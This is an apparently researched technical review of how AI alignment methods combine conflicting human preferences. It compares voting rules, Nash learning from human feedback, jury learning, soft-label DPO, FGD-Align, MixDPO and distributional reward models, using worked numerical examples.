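
When a system has to give everyone the same answer, its developers need a rule for combining conflicting preferences, even if they can model each person's preferences accurately. Voting methods make that rule explicit. People can vote on the label of each preference pair before training begins. Developers can also learn a model of each person and count each model's prediction as a vote, or train a policy to produce answers that would win a vote against any alternative.

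### One set of ballots, five rules

Suppose nine people rank three answers. Four rank them A, B, C. Three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A.

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so A wins with four votes, although five of the nine people put it last. The Borda count gives an answer one point each time a person ranks it above another answer, so B gets 12 points, A gets 8 and C gets 7. Pairwise majority voting compares two answers at a time. B beats A by 5 votes to 4 and C by 7 to 2, so B is the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other one head to head.

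Two other rules assign probabilities to the candidates. A maximal lottery, which is the idea behind Nash learning from human feedback, always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. The other rule draws a voter at random and uses that person's first choice.

One way to measure how much the four supporters of A matter is to leave them out and count again.

| Rule | Result with all nine voters | Result without the four who prefer A |
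|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | B |
| Borda count | B | B |
| Pairwise majority | B | B |
| Maximal lottery | B every time | B every time |
| Random voter | A 44%, B 33%, C 22% | B 60%, C 40% |

Under the Borda count, the four voters widen B's lead over C from 8–7 to 12–7, because B is their second choice. But they don't change the winner under the Borda count, the majority rule or the lottery. With only two answers, every rule except the random voter would pick the majority's favourite, so a minority of 49% would have no effect on the result under those rules.

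### Voting on labels

Halpern and colleagues explain that when developers take a majority vote on each preference pair and then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the winners, the scores follow Copeland's rule. The rule ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, B wins two contests, C wins one and A wins none, so the order is B, C, A.

A model trained on all the individual choices follows the Borda count instead, which gives the order B, A, C. Voting on the labels first therefore moves A, the favourite of the largest group, from second place to last. This can matter even though B comes first either way, because a policy trained with a KL penalty still sometimes produces lower-scoring answers.

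Copeland's rule ignores the size of each victory. C ranks above A only because five people prefer it and four don't. If one of those five changed sides, A would take second place. One voter can reverse a label, but if the majority holds, the label is the same whether one person or four disagreed.

The Borda count is more sensitive to minority votes, but also to which answers the language model generates. Suppose the model generates two near-copies of A, and everyone ranks them just below A. A then wins by 26 points to B's 22, although nobody has changed their mind and B still beats A and both copies head to head.

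Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Copies of an answer then add little to its influence, but developers have to decide how to measure closeness.

### Letting models of people vote

People can't vote on every answer a system might give. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed learning people's preferences in advance and combining them whenever a decision comes up. They used data from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents.

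*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) divides voting-based decision making into three steps. The system learns a model of each person's preferences, combines these into a single model that approximates all of them, and then applies a voting rule to the options in a given dilemma. The single model means the system doesn't have to consult over a million models for each decision, but any disagreement the single model doesn't represent is lost before the vote.

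Each visitor to the Moral Machine supplied only 13 comparisons, too few for an accurate individual model. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) therefore treated a model of each country as one voter, because earlier work had found country models more accurate. This combines voting with clustering, so an opinion held by a minority in every country may have no voter to represent it.

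The paper also compares voting rules over 100 successive decisions. A series of decisions allows compromises that a single decision doesn't. Under majority rule, the same 30% of voters could lose all 100 decisions, whereas a proportional rule would aim to give them their way on about 30.

WeBuildAI, which Lee and colleagues built with a US nonprofit to distribute donated food, needed far fewer models. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), they learned one for each of 18 people, including donors, volunteers, staff and members of organisations that receive food. The models evaluated hundreds of possible recipients by eight features, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Each model ranks the options and the Borda count combines the rankings, according to *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026).

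The Borda count can let a minority block an option that a majority prefers. Suppose there are 100 possible recipients, and all 18 models rank a shelter second. Ten of them rank a food bank first, and the other eight rank it last. The shelter gets 1,764 points and the food bank 990, but the food bank would win a majority vote between the two 10–8.

With jury learning, developers decide how much influence each group has. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) starts with a dataset labelled by annotators from different groups. A developer specifies how many jury seats go to people with particular characteristics. The system, which models each annotator individually, repeatedly draws annotators at random to fill the seats, predicts how each would judge a new example, and averages the predictions within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages.

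Suppose a website removes comments that a jury of 12 gives an average toxicity rating above 3 on a five-point scale. Members of a group that a comment insults would rate it 5, and everyone else would rate it 2. If the group has one seat on the jury, the average is 2.25 and the comment stays, but if it has six, the average is 3.5 and the website removes the comment.

This works only for dissent that correlates with the characteristics used to assign seats. If 10% of people in every group would rate the comment 5, a typical jury would include one of them, however seats were assigned. A few juries would include more by chance and might reach a different verdict, but they would not change the median.

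### Pooling opinions and discouraging exaggeration

Besides clustering, Park and colleagues propose two ways to combine preferences into a single policy. One is to estimate a reward function for each of N people and combine their rewards for every answer:

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α falls below 0, people who give the answer low rewards count for more, and the result approaches the lowest reward anyone gives it. MaxMin-RLHF applies this lowest-reward standard to clusters.

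Suppose four people give answer A a reward of 3 and a fifth gives it 0, while all five give answer B a reward of 2. A has the higher average reward, 2.4 to 2. With α = −1, A's combined score drops to 1.43 while B's stays at 2, so B wins even though only the fifth person prefers it.

As with MaxMin-RLHF, the result depends on where each person's zero point is set, and preference pairs don't contain that information. If both of the fifth person's rewards were 5 points higher, A would win again even at an α of −1.

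Park and colleagues' other method does not use rewards. People state a probability for each answer instead of choosing one, and a similar formula pools the probabilities. For each training step, the algorithm draws the preferred answer at random using the pooled probabilities and then applies DPO.

Some pooling rules reward people for exaggerating. In Park and colleagues' example, one person gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, while everyone else gives A 20% and B 80%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone assigns to each answer, here 20% for A and 40% for B, and rescales them to add up to one. This gives A 33%. But if the dissenter claims to favour A by 87% to 13%, the pooled probability of A rises to about 60%, which is what that person wanted. This works no matter how many others take part.

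To prevent it, Park and colleagues adapt a mechanism from auction theory. They choose the pooled opinion p* that has the smallest total distance from the opinions people report. They then charge each person for the effect of their report on everyone else:

$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, p^*) \;-\; \min_{p}\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, p)$$

Here P_j is person j's reported opinion and d measures distance. The first sum is the others' total distance from the result, and the second is what that total would have been if person i hadn't taken part.

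Suppose d is the squared difference in the probability of A, and four people put that probability at 20% while a fifth puts it at 60%. The pooled probability is 28%. If the dissenter reports honestly, d between their opinion and the result is 0.102 and the charge is 0.026, for a total of 0.128. If the dissenter claims to be 100% sure of A, the result moves to 36%. That lowers d between their true opinion and the result to 0.058 but raises the charge to 0.102, so the total rises to 0.160. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is the best policy under this mechanism, whatever the others report.

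However, the charge is also higher for honest dissenters. In this example, the person at 60% pays 16 times as much as each person at 20%, because an unusual opinion moves the result further from what everyone else wants. The proof assumes that people weigh the charge against the result in the same units. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect such charges as a tax, or that a company could adjust annotators' pay, either of which would cost people money for holding minority views.

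### Training a policy to win votes

Nash learning from human feedback puts the policy's answers to a vote. Developers first train a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who would prefer each one. They then look for a policy that no other policy can beat:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in practice, developers approach this solution through self-play, in which the policy competes against versions of itself, with the usual KL penalty.

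For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery. This is a set of probabilities under which the policy's answer wins at least as many votes as it loses, on average, against any competing answer. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always produces it.

The method differs most from ordinary reward modelling when no answer beats all the others. Suppose the last two of the nine voters change their ranking from C, B, A to C, A, B. Now A beats B by 6–3, B beats C by 7–2, and C beats A by 5–4. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because scoring the answers puts them in a single order.

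The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. Against A, for example, B loses by more than C wins, but C is drawn more often, so the losses and wins cancel out. These probabilities aren't proportional to support. C is the first choice of two voters but gets three times the probability of B, which is the first choice of three. B's probability fell from 100% to 11% because two people reversed their order of A and B.

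Maximal lotteries preserve variety only when majorities form a cycle. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the lottery chooses A every time. With a KL penalty, the policy may still produce B, but how often it does so depends partly on the reference model.

Exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, which is an advantage over the Borda count. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change it, however slight the differences.

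### What theory guarantees

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that it should guide how developers handle diverse human feedback. A basic method in social choice theory is to state axioms, which are properties that any reasonable rule for combining preferences should have, and to prove which rules have them.

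Unanimity, among the weakest axioms, requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule must rank the preferred answer higher. The Borda count satisfies this, and so does a reward model that can give every answer its own score. But Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a reward model can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

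Suppose the features are detail and courtesy. Everyone likes courtesy a little, 60% of people strongly want more detail, and 40% strongly want less. Annotators see the following kinds of pair equally often.

| How the first answer differs from the second | Share who choose the first answer |
|---|---|
| 10 units more detail | 60% |
| 1 unit more detail, 1 unit less courtesy | 60% |
| 0.1 units more courtesy | 100% |

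The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives detail a weight of 0.04 and courtesy a weight of −0.16. It therefore scores the less courteous answer higher in the last kind of pair, although every annotator chose the more courteous one.

The error comes from treating a lasting disagreement as random variation. The Bradley–Terry model fits a 60–40 split on a 10-unit difference in detail by giving detail a very small weight. With that weight, a 1-unit difference should split people almost evenly, yet the split there is also 60–40. The model fits this second split by giving courtesy a negative weight, as if people disliked it. The split is actually the same because each camp gives the same answer however large the difference in detail is. The unanimous pair differs so little in courtesy that it can't correct the weight.

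According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge's proof covers many loss functions besides the usual one, and Hollender and Kraiczy later extended it to more flexible reward models. So disagreement about one thing can cause a method to misjudge even the preferences that everyone shares.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied a different problem in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, which is how much average reward a rule can lose because it sees only choices. They measure the loss with distortion:

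$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average reward that any policy could achieve}}{\text{average reward of the chosen policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 means people get all the value they could have had, and a distortion of 5 means they get a fifth of it. Rewards r lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter η sets how consistently people choose the answer they value more. The chance of choosing A over B is σ(η(r(A) − r(B))).

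Distortion can be large when the majority is almost indifferent and the minority has strong preferences. Suppose η is 10, 90% of people value A at 0.023 and B at 0, and the other 10% value A at 0 and B at 1. The first group chooses A only 56% of the time because its preference is weak, while the second group almost always chooses B. A still wins just over half of all choices, so any rule that follows the majority of choices picks A. A's average reward is 0.021 and B's is 0.1, which makes the distortion nearly 5.

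Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one anonymous comparison, any rule has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2 as η grows. Nash learning achieves this limit, so its guarantee is the best possible. A reward model trained in the usual way and followed without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about η, and it may be as high as a multiple of η². Despite its better guarantee, Nash learning would choose A in this example and ignore the people with most at stake.

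Arrow's theorem (1951) shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of apparently reasonable axioms at once. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, proves similar impossibility theorems for votes based on only a sample of people and issues, as in preference learning.

### Building a voting rule into the loss

An and Du argue in their review that every training loss already acts as a rule for combining preferences, whether or not its designers intended it to. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) try to let developers choose the rule. Majority rules count wins and losses, and a neural network can't learn from a count that jumps suddenly as the scores change, so *Differential Voting* replaces the counts with smooth curves.

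One of their losses approximates Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices:

$$L_{\text{Kemeny}} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{y\,\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores, and y is 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and −1 otherwise. When τ is small, the loss is close to 0 if the chosen answer has the higher score and close to 1 otherwise. For the original nine voters, Kemeny's ranking is B, C, A, which contradicts 10 of the 27 pairwise choices. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues also minimises the number of contradicted choices, but it is designed to recover average utility.

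The other new loss is meant to approximate Copeland's rule:

$$L_{\text{Copeland}} = -\,y\tanh\!\Big[\beta\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac12\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

The tanh curve levels off, so a choice between options whose scores are already far apart has little further effect. The last term stops the scores from growing without limit.

This loss is less closely related to Copeland's rule than its name suggests. An and colleagues prove that, for any pair considered alone, the best scores favour the majority's choice. But each annotator's choice still contributes to the loss, so a pair that splits 7–2 gets five times the weight of one that splits 5–4, whereas Copeland's rule would weight them equally. As the tanh curve approaches a step and the last term becomes negligible, minimising the loss amounts to following Kemeny's rule.

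An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate score for each option. The Kemeny loss produced rankings closer to the Kemeny ranking than the ordinary loss did. When preferences came from a mixture of hidden contexts, the Kemeny loss always chose the Condorcet winner if one existed, whereas the ordinary loss often didn't. The Copeland loss found the Copeland winner when majorities were clear but was unreliable when votes were nearly tied.

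These tests confirm that changing the loss can change the winner. They don't cover language models, real annotators or the later step of training a policy. Neither loss gives minorities more influence in general. For the nine voters, both Copeland's and Kemeny's rules put A last, while the Borda count puts it second.

### An experiment with real ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI-26) directly compares majority voting with alternatives. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts related to gender. They used a five-point scale to rate each answer on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

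Ali and colleagues then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time. The table shows the average change relative to the untrained models and roughly how many ratings each version would contain if nothing else were removed.

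| Treatment of the ratings | Ratings left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that treating it as noise weakens training.

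The advantage of keeping every rating may come partly from having more training data. Keeping one person's rating for each answer should preserve roughly the same mix of opinions with a third as many ratings, but it did slightly worse than majority voting. The main text doesn't mention adjusting for training set size. Differences in size could also explain why the small set of unanimous ratings did so badly.

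Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, although, like majority voting, it reduces each answer's ratings to a single number. Minority ratings can still affect an average. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 4, the majority rating is 1 but the average is 2. If they rate it 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding minority ratings, but it doesn't show that developers need to keep each rating separate.

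It also doesn't measure whether the trained models served dissenters better. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so people may disagree about how much caution is desirable. A lower score from GPT-4o-mini may therefore not be an improvement for everyone. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their sample included too few conservatives, older people and members of gender minorities.

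Their data also suggest a limit to assigning jury seats by demographic group. People of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation had low agreement on toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44), so a juror chosen as a conservative or a woman would represent only one of many views within that group.

### Outvoted or treated as noise?

Pan and colleagues' first criticism, that these methods treat disagreement as noise, applies well to majority labels. Halpern and colleagues themselves say that developers who use majority labels disregard the size of each majority as noise. But a vote doesn't have to imply that the losing side was mistaken. The four people who prefer A in the example may be right about their own tastes and still lose.

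It matters whether the dataset keeps the losing votes. Developers who have the nine full rankings can apply all five rules and compare the results. If they have only the majority labels, they know that B beats A, B beats C, and C beats A, but they can't tell that A was the most common first choice, or that one contest ended 5–4 and another 7–2.

Nash learning comes between these cases. Its preference model can accurately record that four people in nine prefer A to B, but the policy trained on it may never produce A. Like a pooled reward model, the preference model can't distinguish lasting disagreement between groups from inconsistency within individuals. The individual models in WeBuildAI and jury learning do show who disagrees with whom, even when the final result doesn't.

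Some of these methods can be criticised for forcing people into discrete groups, but voting does not require groups. Country models and jury seats depend on them, while the Borda count and maximal lotteries use people's preferences without sorting anyone.

Giving minority votes more influence also has a drawback. Following a random voter is the only one of the five rules that gives each answer a chance proportional to its first-choice votes. But it would produce A 44% of the time, and most of the nine voters consider A the worst answer.

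## What do methods that keep disagreement in the training signal do instead?

Developers can also train a model on how people's ratings are split, without choosing a winning answer or working out who agrees with whom. In the toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues, keeping every rating worked better than majority voting. But a model can learn that people are divided and still never produce the answer the minority prefers.

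### Soft labels

The simplest method replaces the majority label with a soft label. For the 3–2 pair, the target becomes 0.6 and the loss is

$$L = -0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d)$$

where d is A's score minus B's. This is the loss for the five separate choices divided by five, so the best gap is again 0.41. A soft label is just a compact record of anonymous choices and has the same limits.

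DPO can use soft labels in the same way, with d as the gap between the rewards that the policy's probabilities imply. Researchers call this version conservative DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that it handles closely divided pairs badly and proposes another loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,d\big)$$

Here p is the soft label. The multiplier 2p − 1 is 1 for a unanimous pair, which gives ordinary DPO. It is 0.2 for the 3–2 pair and 0 for an even split, so evenly split pairs have no effect on training. The table shows how hard each method pushes the policy towards A on the 3–2 pair. A negative number is a push towards B.

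| Policy's implied chance that people prefer A | Majority label | Soft label | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.07 |

The soft label sets the proportion the policy should learn, so training stops at 60%. Geometric averaging uses disagreement only to set how much the pair counts. Its updates are weaker but never stop, so with enough training on this pair alone, the policy would become as certain as if it had learned from the majority label.

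The paper supports this with a simulation in which a policy chooses among 100 actions. Rewards rise steadily across the range, and the training examples cluster around actions 20 and 70. Conservative DPO fitted the data accurately, but its most likely action stayed in a low-reward region. Ordinary DPO and geometric averaging gave more probability to high-reward actions. A model can therefore predict well how preferences are split and still produce worse answers.

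However, one reward function generated all the preferences in that simulation, so any choice of the lower-reward action was noise by construction. The soft labels in the language model experiments came from another model, PaLM 2-L, rather than people. Neither test shows that a policy should move past 60% when the other 40% really want something else.

Soft labels don't guarantee that the policy's answers reflect the split either. With a β of 0.1, the policy can still produce A 98% of the time on the 3–2 pair, as calculated earlier. The target of 0.6 limits the model's confidence but contains no information about who dissented.

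### FGD-Align, step by step

Pan and colleagues propose FGD-Align in place of clustering, personalisation and voting. It also trains on a soft label, but calculates the label in several steps. The method draws on fuzzy group decision-making, a theory that represents vague judgements as ranges.

The method first converts each judgement into a low, a middle and a high value. "A is clearly better" becomes (0.8, 0.9, 1.0), "A is slightly better" becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), and a tie becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). "B is slightly better" becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and "B is clearly better" becomes (0.0, 0.1, 0.2). If annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5, a one-point difference counts as slightly better and a larger one as clearly better.

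Suppose that on the 3–2 pair, three annotators say A is clearly more helpful and two say the same of B. Their middle values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1.

FGD-Align then estimates a robust consensus, using a statistical technique that prevents extreme values from distorting an average. It starts from the median, which is 0.9, and calculates each annotator's squared distance from it. These distances are 0 for the majority and 0.64 for the two dissenters. Each annotator gets the weight

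$$w_k = \left(1-\left(\frac{d_k}{4.685\,s}\right)^2\right)^2 \ \text{ if } d_k \le 4.685\,s, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

where d_k is the annotator's squared distance and s is an estimate of how spread out the distances are. To get s, the method finds the median distance, measures how far each distance is from it, takes the median of those differences, and multiplies by 1.4826.

Three of the five distances are 0, so both medians and s are also 0. The two dissenters are beyond the cutoff and get no weight. The other three keep theirs, although the software needs a small correction to avoid dividing zero by zero. The robust consensus is therefore 0.9, as if everyone had clearly preferred A. Whenever more than half of the annotators give identical judgements, the others get no weight in the same way, even if they differ by only one step.

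The dissenters return in the next stage. FGD-Align gives each annotator a consistency score, which is 1 minus the distance between their judgement and the consensus. The majority score 1 and the dissenters 0.2. The method sorts annotators from most to least consistent and assigns weights by position, using the curve

$$Q(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(r-0.5)}}, \qquad w_k = Q\!\left(\frac{k}{5}\right) - Q\!\left(\frac{k-1}{5}\right)$$

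The five weights are 0.04, 0.22, 0.46, 0.22 and 0.04. The dissenters hold the last two positions, so together they have a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.40 if everyone counted equally. The weighted total is

$$0.724\times 0.9 + 0.262\times 0.1 \approx 0.68$$

The weights add up to 0.987, and rescaling them to add up to 1 would give a result of 0.69. A simple average of the judgements would be 0.58, so the ordering moves the result towards the majority. A single dissenter among five annotators would have a weight of only 0.04.

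These formulas have a problem when annotators split evenly. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and if two give 0.9 and two give 0.1, the median is 0.5. All four are equally far from it, so s is 0, their weights are zero, and the method can't calculate a consensus. If the software falls back on 0.5, all four have the same consistency score and their order is arbitrary. The result is 0.78 if the two who prefer A are in the middle of the order, and 0.21 if they are at the ends.

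When annotators judge answers on several criteria, FGD-Align combines the results and gives more weight to criteria on which annotators agree, as measured by a weighted kappa. Suppose all five annotators call the answers equally truthful, and kappa is 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.6 for truthfulness. Helpfulness then gets a third of the weight, and the combined result is 0.55, compared with 0.59 under equal weights. Disagreement about helpfulness therefore reduces the influence of all the helpfulness judgments, including the majority's.

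If helpfulness is the only criterion, the combined range is 0.58, 0.68 and 0.78. FGD-Align averages the three numbers to get 0.68 and uses this as the target in the soft-label loss:

$$L = -0.68\log\sigma(d) - 0.32\log\sigma(-d)$$

The best gap is now 0.75, compared with 0.41 for the simple vote share. At a β of 0.1, a policy that starts equally likely to produce either answer would produce A more than 99.9% of the time. The dissenters affect the target, but less than they would if every vote counted equally, and you can't tell from the final number who they were.

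### How well does FGD-Align work?

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and tested it on 200 pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement from each of two human preference datasets. The table shows the results for MultiPref. IPO and SimPO are variants of DPO, and all three used majority labels for training.

| Model | Accuracy on agreed pairs | Closeness to 0.5 on divided pairs | AUROC |
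|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72.5% | 0.920 | 0.726 |
| DPO | 79.5% | 0.900 | 0.751 |
| IPO | 84.0% | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| SimPO | 89.5% | 0.597 | 0.746 |
| FGD-Align | 90.0% | 0.921 | 0.812 |

FGD-Align came first on every measure, though its lead over SimPO in accuracy was one test pair. It also came first on HelpSteer2, with an accuracy of 96.5% and an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 92.5% and 0.810 for DPO.

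The third column is 1 minus the average distance between the model's predicted probability and 0.5. This score is highest when the model predicts 0.5 on every divided pair, whatever the actual split. If people divide 75 to 25, a model that predicts this exactly scores 0.75, while one that predicts an even split scores 1. A model that matched FGD-Align's own target of 0.68 on the 3–2 pair would score 0.82. The model scored 0.920 before any preference training, so FGD-Align's 0.921 shows that training did not make it overconfident, but does not show that it learned how people split.

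AUROC is better evidence because it measures how often the model is less certain about a random pair that people disagree on than about a random pair they agree on. A model that always predicted 0.5 would do no better than chance. By this measure, FGD-Align did learn something about which pairs divide people.

It is less clear that the elaborate calculation is necessary. The paper compares FGD-Align with soft labels that have the same value for every pair, which reached 71–74% accuracy, but its main comparisons omit the obvious alternative, each pair's vote share. The paper also reports that using ranges instead of single numbers raised accuracy from 85.5% to 90.0%, a difference of nine test pairs. But every range extends 0.1 on either side of its middle value, so the published formulas give the same target with or without the ranges, and something else must explain the improvement.

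Another experiment used four language models instead of people as annotators. Ordinary DPO reached 78.5% accuracy with majority labels, 81.5% with labels from Copeland's rule, and 85.5% with labels from FGD-Align's calculation. Replacing those last labels with soft targets raised accuracy to 90.0%. This suggests that both FGD-Align's calculation and its soft targets help, at least when the disagreement is between language models.

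The policy's own answers also became more varied with FGD-Align. On prompts where annotators had disagreed, the entropy of its answers, a measure of variety, rose from 6.66 before training to 6.87, whereas it fell to 5.75 with DPO and 1.33 with SimPO. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers included those the minority preferred, and varied wording alone doesn't show that they did.

### Margins and preference strength

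Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep one preferred answer for each pair but require a larger gap in scores when people agree. Their loss subtracts a margin m:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big), \qquad m=\frac{|n_A-n/2|}{n/2}$$

Here n_A is the number of people, out of n, who chose A. A 5–0 vote gives a margin of 1 and a 3–2 vote gives 0.2. When the two scores are equal, the unanimous pair pushes them apart about a third more strongly than the divided one. But on either pair the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the margin doesn't keep the reward model's predicted preference for A at 60% when the vote is 3–2.

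Hardly any datasets have enough votes for this, so Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama-3-70B judge each pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and used the variation to estimate how much people would disagree. This is risky because a model's answers can vary on a pair that people agree about, or consistently match the majority's choice on a pair that divides them.

The reward model was tested on 150 pairs for which three annotators had estimated how ten people would vote. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at about 0.80. The method makes the reward model somewhat better calibrated but doesn't record who disagrees. The experiment didn't include training a policy.

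Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, instead allow the strength of preference to vary. In ordinary DPO, β is a fixed number that also determines how consistently the model expects people to choose the better answer. MixDPO draws it from a distribution and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

MixDPO learns a distribution p(β) together with the policy, where β multiplies Δ, the difference between the two answers' scores. If β is 0.1 half of the time and 3 the other half, people are predicted to choose the higher-scoring answer 74% of the time when Δ is 1. When Δ is 5, they are still predicted to choose the lower-scoring answer 19% of the time. With a single β that matched the 74% figure, that share would be less than 1%. MixDPO can therefore fit a steady share of dissenting choices without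 shrinking the gap between the scores.

But β is always positive, so every possible value of β favours the same answer. If 40% of people firmly prefer B, MixDPO can represent their choices only as weak preferences for A that happened to come out as B. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. It doesn't record who disagrees, and dissent mainly leads the model to predict less consistent choices.

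The results depend on the distribution chosen for β. On PRISM, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a policy based on the small model Pythia-2.8B beat its starting point in 51.1% of comparisons after ordinary DPO, 59.6% with a log-normal distribution, and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the gamma version reduced the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%, while the log-normal version raised it to 71.7%.

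On PRISM, MixDPO also increased the average gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers across demographic groups. The learned β varied more on PRISM than on the dialogue data. Imai and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more varied preferences, but people who choose inconsistently could produce the same pattern.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model keeps information about disagreement that a single score can't hold. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed an early version together with their proof about the Borda count. Their model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, as if different people's scores followed a normal distribution. The chance of preferring A to B is

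$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

A 60–40 split requires the fraction in brackets to be 0.25. A difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 gives that value, but so does a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10, so the model has to estimate the spread from many comparisons. If an answer often loses to poor answers and often beats good ones, a large spread explains its record better than a middling score does. Like a soft label, the spread mixes persistent disagreement between people with inconsistency in each person's own choices.

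Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a version that predicts the probability of each of several score levels. They tested both on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained only on helpfulness, 77% for one trained only on harmlessness, and 53% for one trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two instructions, even though the reward models weren't told which instruction applied.

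They then used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The version with score levels did so on 32.1% when it ranked answers by their mean score, but on 13.4% when it ranked them by a pessimistic score, the level that only 1% of its predicted scores fell below. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

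This result was notable in 2023, but the jailbreaks date from that year and the test didn't train a policy. The disagreement was between two sets of instructions, not between people with different tastes. The improvement came from avoiding divisive answers, and predicting a spread didn't help by itself.

Avoiding divisive answers favours people who object to an answer over people who need it. Suppose the information about grants for low-income students is worth 10 to the 20% of students who need it and −1 to everyone else. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation 4.4, so a normal distribution puts the pessimistic score at about −9, although nobody values the information at less than −1. An answer worth 0 to everyone would rank higher. Predicting score levels would avoid the exaggeration, but the pessimistic score would still be −1, so the answer worth 0 would still rank higher.

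### Finding the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues improved on this model by training it on how strongly each annotator preferred an answer. They treat a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns means and spreads that reproduce the proportion of annotators in each category. Training also accounts for people's tendency to give similar answers similar scores.

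In the table, the average score difference between the two answers is zero for both a near-tie and an even split between strong preferences, but the categories let the model distinguish them.

| Standard deviation of the score difference | Tie | Slight preference for either answer | Significant preference for A | Significant preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
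| 3 | 13% | 25% | 31% | 31% |

For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. They counted an answer as divisive if the model gave high probabilities to both 1 and 5.

They compared how well these models and ordinary reward models could find pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite answers.

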